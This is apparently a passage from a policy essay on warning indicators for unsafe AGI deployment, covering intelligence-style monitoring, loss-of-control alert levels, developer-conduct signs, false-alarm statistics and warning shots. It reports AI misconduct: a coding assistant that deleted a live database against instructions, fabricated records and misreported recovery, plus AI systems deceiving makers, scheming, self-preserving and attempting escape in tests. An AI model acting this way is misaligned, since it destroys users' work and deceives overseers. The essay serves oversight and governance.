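A planner can also use the branch to decide where to put effort. If a prepared response halves the rival's chance of deploying immediately in B, the total risk falls from 55 to 46 percent. Halving the chance of the worse decision in A, C or D lowers it only to about 50 percent. Different numbers would change this ranking, so the planner should try several sets of numbers and favour responses that help in most of them.

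A more realistic branch would need more actors. A group that copied the leader's model in month 1 could deploy it before the rival had a working system, and no response in the table would prevent this. Only a company's staff or an embedded evaluator would see the signals in B and C, because they appear inside the company. Every response also has to be in place before month 0. For example, if the auditor arrives only after the rival has nearly caught up, there may be no earlier plan to compare with the new one.

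## Indicators that could warn of an unsafe deployment

In the example of a rival three months behind, each stage has a signal to watch for and a response prepared in advance. Intelligence agencies call this method indications and warning. They have used it since the late 1940s, when American analysts began listing what the Soviet Union would probably do before it started a war, such as alerting its troops and moving supplies forward.

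### How indications and warning works

An indicator is a sign that analysts have decided to look for, and an indication is evidence that it has appeared. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, use this distinction to monitor AI. For example, "a developer shortens its safety tests" is an indicator, and a revised schedule that cuts testing from five months to two is an indication.

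Analysts begin by naming the event they fear. They list the steps that must come before it, choose observable signs of each step, and decide how to respond to each sign. A 2022 article in the CIA's journal recommends mapping the steps and conditions that lead to the event, emphasizing what people do.

An unsafe deployment could occur when an AGI developer puts a system to use, internally or externally, before finishing the tests it had said in writing were necessary. For this to happen, the developer must first have a working system, then someone must cut or ignore the test plan, managers must overrule any objections, and staff or customers must get access. These steps leave traces such as a new schedule, an unresolved fault report and a longer list of users. A developer that never wrote a test plan leaves fewer traces, so the lack of a plan should itself count as a warning sign. A group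 that has copied someone else's model may leave no traces until it acts.

Analysts decide on the responses in advance because a warning helps only if someone acts on it. In late October 1950, American forces in Korea captured Chinese soldiers and identified their units. By mid-November, an intelligence committee in Washington thought China was likely to intervene on a large scale. But nobody ordered the American-led force to stop advancing, and late that month a massive Chinese offensive came close to destroying it.

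People who need warning signs can miss them even when they are public. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had already seen China's progress in papers, patents and commercial activity. Officials seldom talked to these researchers. Outside observers had also assumed that better AI always requires better chips, but DeepSeek's engineers had tailored their software to the chips they could get.

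Rapid progress shows that an AI developer could soon deploy a dangerous system, but it is little evidence of whether the developer will do so carelessly. Every competitor builds up its capability, including those that fully intend to finish their tests. In military warning, by contrast, an unusual build-up of troops is among the best signs that a state means to attack, since few states pay for one without expecting to use it.

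### Warning levels for AI systems

In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven behaviours that could lead to a loss of control over AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. They found that all seven had already occurred, in experiments or in real use.

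The framework has six levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours. At level 1, they appear only in research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same behaviour. At level 3, incidents form a consistent pattern across different deployments, and by level 4 they are widespread and have caused measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed, corrections do not work and the harm is large-scale. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the framework, Verma says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene before the risk grows.

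Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is, and their examples show why people might disagree about it. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also see deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and the criteria for level 4 include three behaviours in a single case, concealment and measurable harm.

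The levels describe how AI systems behave, so they are not enough to identify a rogue actor, which requires watching people. An AI that does exactly what a terrorist tells it to do would remain at level 0. Two companies might find the same worrying behaviour in their models, and one might stop training, as OpenAI partly did in July 2026, while the other carried on. Both models would be at the same level, even though the company that carried on is far more likely to deploy an unsafe system.

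### Choosing signs early

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose warning signs before anyone sees an incident. They call these signs canaries, after the birds coal miners used to detect bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to an important event, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on, or that every route to the event includes.

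As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone mapped AI milestones using interviews with 25 experts about what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. They drew the arrows between milestones themselves and chose three as canaries, or early warning signs. The first was flexible memory, which they thought would allow a system to learn continually and revise old conclusions. The second was the ability to break information into separate parts that can be recombined, and the third was the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions. They stress that the map is far from definitive. It also lacks tests for the milestones, so two observers could disagree about whether AI had reached one.

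Their other illustration, about manipulating voters, is closer to the problem of rogue actors. They suggest asking people who run online influence campaigns what still holds them back. Researchers could likewise ask engineers and release managers at AI companies what stops their employers from deploying a system early. If most answered that the head of security must approve every release, a change to that rule would be a canary, because every early release would have to get past that rule.

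The method works only if enough time passes between the canary and the event it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some milestones could lead to very rapid further progress. They would still rather monitor too many canaries than miss an important one, so they favour a low threshold for choosing them.

### Signs in a developer's conduct

The seven signs below concern companies that develop AI.

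| Indicator | Why it should matter | Who can observe it | How it could mislead | Who follows it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's lead narrows | The leader has more reason to skip tests, and the runner-up has more hope of winning | Anyone, for public models; only insiders, for unreleased ones | Public models may be a poor guide to internal ones | Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI measure how far open-weight models lag. The AI Futures Project has estimated the gaps between leading companies. |
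| Safety tests become shorter | An unsafe deployment usually requires cutting the planned tests | Staff, auditors and evaluators inside the company | Automation may complete the same tests faster | Companies have the schedules; whether any outsider compares them is unclear |
| Safety gets a smaller share of resources | Safety researchers may fall behind the systems they study | Managers, and auditors with access to budgets and computing records | The amount may grow while the share falls, and companies can relabel ordinary product work as safety | Unclear |
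| Internal models pull further ahead of public ones | Outsiders cannot examine the systems that matter most | Staff and evaluators with internal access | The company may be holding a model back out of caution | METR has examined progress inside Anthropic, and companies publish occasional figures |
| The company withdraws a commitment | It may be preparing to do what it had promised not to | Anyone, if the promise was public | The old rule may have been unworkable, and a company can break a promise without withdrawing it | GovAI has analysed Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes |
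| The company becomes more secretive | Rivals cannot confirm that it is holding back | Reviewers who see what it removes from its reports | Secrecy may keep dangerous methods from careless developers | METR has listed the kinds of evidence that Anthropic removed from one assessment |
| Safety staff leave | They know about problems that outsiders can't see | Colleagues and journalists | People also leave for money, exhaustion or a new company | Journalists report individual cases; whether anyone keeps a full count is unclear |

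Most of these signs need a numerical threshold before anyone can use them. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and normally loses 15 a year, or just under four a quarter. If they leave independently, eight or more will leave in about 4 percent of quarters by chance. An analyst who investigates whenever eight or more leave in a quarter would expect roughly one false alarm every six years. People often leave in groups, for instance to start a company together, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

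The share of computing power that a company uses for safety can also be misleading. If the company triples its computing power from 100 units to 300 and doubles the part used for safety from 10 to 20, the share falls from 10 to about 7 percent, although its safety researchers have twice as much computing power. An auditor would need to know both the share and the amount, and it would also help to know whether the company had changed its definition of safety work.

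Another difficulty is that an indicator may appear too late for a well-planned response. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, rank indicators by how well they single out one future and by how early they appear. More than six months' notice allows a well-planned response, while one to three months allows only a quick one. A narrowing lead can be visible early but is common in races that end well, whereas a cut in the test plan is more specific but may appear only weeks before deployment.

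States and small groups call for separate lists of indicators. *AI 2040: Plan A* suggests that missing chips or a data centre's electricity use might reveal a state's secret project. For a group with a stolen model, the best available sign may be the developer's report of the theft.

### What one alarm is worth

Unsafe deployments are probably rare in any given quarter, so most warnings from even a good indicator will be false alarms. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each quarter of heading towards an unsafe deployment, and an indicator appears in 80 percent of the quarters when the developer is doing so and 10 percent of the quarters when it isn't. About 93 percent of the indicator's warnings would then be false alarms.

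Suppose a developer is heading towards an unsafe deployment in 100 of every 10,000 quarters, and an indicator appears in 80 of those 100 quarters and in 990 of the other 9,900. The indicator then appears in 1,070 quarters, and the developer is heading towards an unsafe deployment in only 80 of them, or about 7.5 percent. When the indicator does not appear, the chance is about 0.2 percent.

If a second indicator has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's, both appear in 64 of the dangerous quarters and 99 of the others. A quarter in which both appear therefore has about a 39 percent chance of being dangerous.

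Real indicators often appear together for an innocent reason. For example, several safety researchers might resign because their company withdrew a commitment that had become unworkable. If half the time the second indicator merely repeats the first, two alarms mean only about a 12 percent chance of danger. An analyst who counts every newspaper story about the same resignation as a new alarm gains no information after the first story.

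Watching more indicators also makes it more likely that several will appear by chance. If an analyst watches seven, each with the error rates above, at least two will appear in 15 percent of ordinary quarters. An alarm that goes off whenever at least two appear would be right only 6 percent of the time. Requiring at least four would raise this to 78 percent, provided all the errors were independent. Analysts should therefore decide beforehand which combinations matter, instead of looking for a pattern after a few indicators have appeared.

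Some signs deserve much more weight than others. Suppose 1 percent of quarters are dangerous, and a narrow lead is present in 90 percent of dangerous quarters and 60 percent of ordinary ones. Seeing a narrow lead raises the chance of danger from 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. If cuts to the test plan occur in 60 percent of dangerous quarters and 3 percent of ordinary ones, seeing a cut raises the chance to 17 percent. Watching for cuts would miss more dangerous quarters than watching for a narrow lead, but a cut is much stronger evidence of danger.

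A 7.5 percent chance that a case is real can justify action if the action is cheap. Sending an auditor is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in a real case is more than 13 times the cost of the visit. Ordering a company to stop all its training costs far more, so a regulator might reasonably wait for a second, independent sign. The prepared responses should therefore become stronger as the evidence gets stronger.

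### False alarms and trust

With six developers and seven indicators for each, the error rates above would produce about 17 false alarms a year. After investigating all of them, officials might not investigate the next alarm.

Designers of industrial alarms usually set them to go off at the slightest deviation, because missing a real emergency could be disastrous. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most alarms are false as a result, and that operators who experience many false alarms respond more slowly and less often. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) likewise reports that hazard warnings become less effective at getting people to act when there are many false alarms.

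Studies of tornadoes provide the most direct evidence on whether false alarms lead to more deaths, but they disagree. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. They found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where recent local false alarms had been more frequent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

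*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in total. It found that a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms did not predict whether residents in the southeastern United States took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to the paper.

The earlier study has the advantage of measuring deaths and injuries, the outcome that matters. But regions with many false alarms may differ in other ways that are hard to adjust for. The surveys measured people's responses more directly, but people do not always describe their own behaviour accurately. Neither study covers officials who receive a confidential warning about a company. These officials would know exactly how often previous warnings had been wrong, so false alarms might affect them more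 than they affect householders who never learn the rate.

If trust does decline, a less sensitive indicator may protect people better. If officials act on only half the alarms from the indicator that detects 80 percent of dangerous quarters, they respond to 40 percent of those quarters. A stricter indicator might detect 60 percent of dangerous quarters but give a false alarm in 2 percent of ordinary ones. If officials acted on 90 percent of its alarms, they would respond to 54 percent of dangerous quarters. Choosing the stricter indicator conflicts with Cremer and Whittlestone's advice to accept more false positives, though they were considering the burden of monitoring, not of intervention. Using a long list of indicators for monitoring and a short one for intervention would address both concerns.

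The wording of an alert can also help preserve trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 study of volcanoes, suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions. An alert that gives a 7.5 percent chance that a company will deploy an untested system can be accurate even if the company never does, whereas a flat prediction of deployment would be wrong. The same study notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption did not follow.

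### Should the indicators be public?

The race models have conflicting implications for whether developers should publish their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this information can raise the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capability undermines restraint. Most of the signs in the table instead concern conduct, such as how long a developer tests its systems, which it can disclose without revealing how capable they are.

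Publishing information about companies' safety conduct could lead their rivals to take more risks. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to become less careful after seeing a rival make an unsafe choice. If a company learned that its main competitor had halved its tests, it might do the same. But a false rumour could have the same effect, and rivals are less likely to believe such a rumour about a company that can prove it has followed its test plan.

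Companies can also manipulate an indicator once they know others are watching it. A developer could keep five months of tests on its schedule but drop the difficult ones. It could discourage resignations with generous pay or strict contracts. Keeping the indicators secret would make this harder, but then outsiders could not check whether the people monitoring the indicators were competent and fair.

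Cremer and Whittlestone favour openness for a different reason. They argue that developers know much more about coming changes than the people who will live with them, and that early signs would give the public time to debate what it wants. They also acknowledge that a good map of milestones could speed up AI progress by showing researchers what to work on next. That risk applies mostly to technical milestones, since a list of companies that have cut their safety budgets would not help anyone build AGI.

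It therefore seems reasonable to publish indicators of conduct and their definitions, and to restrict the details of unreleased capabilities. Evaluators inside the company could keep its methods confidential and tell rivals whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. Rivals would need to trust those evaluators, and might reasonably refuse to if the company had chosen and paid them. Some indicators can't be restricted. For example, anyone can test public models to estimate how far one leads another, so withholding an official estimate would hide little.

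### Whether warning shots lead to action

A warning shot would be the most visible sign, but people disagree about whether it would change anything. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against waiting for one. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the supplement describes the public response as "a collective shrug". Each new incident may seem only slightly worse than the last, so there may never be a moment when everyone becomes alarmed.

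According to the supplement, people would probably not learn the right lesson from a large disaster either. Researchers could not rule out that the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Governments still did not agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though few scientists do this work and the supplement describes its benefits as negligible. If a terrorist used AI to cause a pandemic, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

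Tan's model supports this pessimism, because a limited disaster in the model does not slow the race unless governments change the payoffs. The case of the 737 MAX, which kept flying after its first crash, also supports it.

Some past disasters also led to effective responses. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers investigated the causes and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Thorough investigations of air crashes have made flying very safe. The supplement cites these cases but argues that AI developers understand their systems too poorly to learn from failures in the same way. That objection applies much less to correcting a developer's conduct than to repairing an AI system, because a regulator can find out who shortened a test without understanding how the AI works.

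A limited AI incident led to OpenAI's partial pause in 2026. This is far from an international halt, but a series of small responses could put in place rules and inspectors that make a larger response possible later.

A country may respond strongly to a frightening demonstration of a rival's AI by competing harder instead of becoming more cautious. The United States responded this way after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and created a new agency for advanced research the following year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which according to the supplement was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. People who have a plan ready can therefore determine the response to a shock, even when their plan has little to do with what caused it.

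Governments have reason to prepare plans before an incident. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends developing emergency protocols, and Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest rehearsing response plans as well as writing them. A government could decide now which tests a developer must repeat after its system escapes, who may order a pause and what evidence would end the pause. If it started drafting these rules after the incident, a rival two months behind might deploy its own system before the rules were finished.
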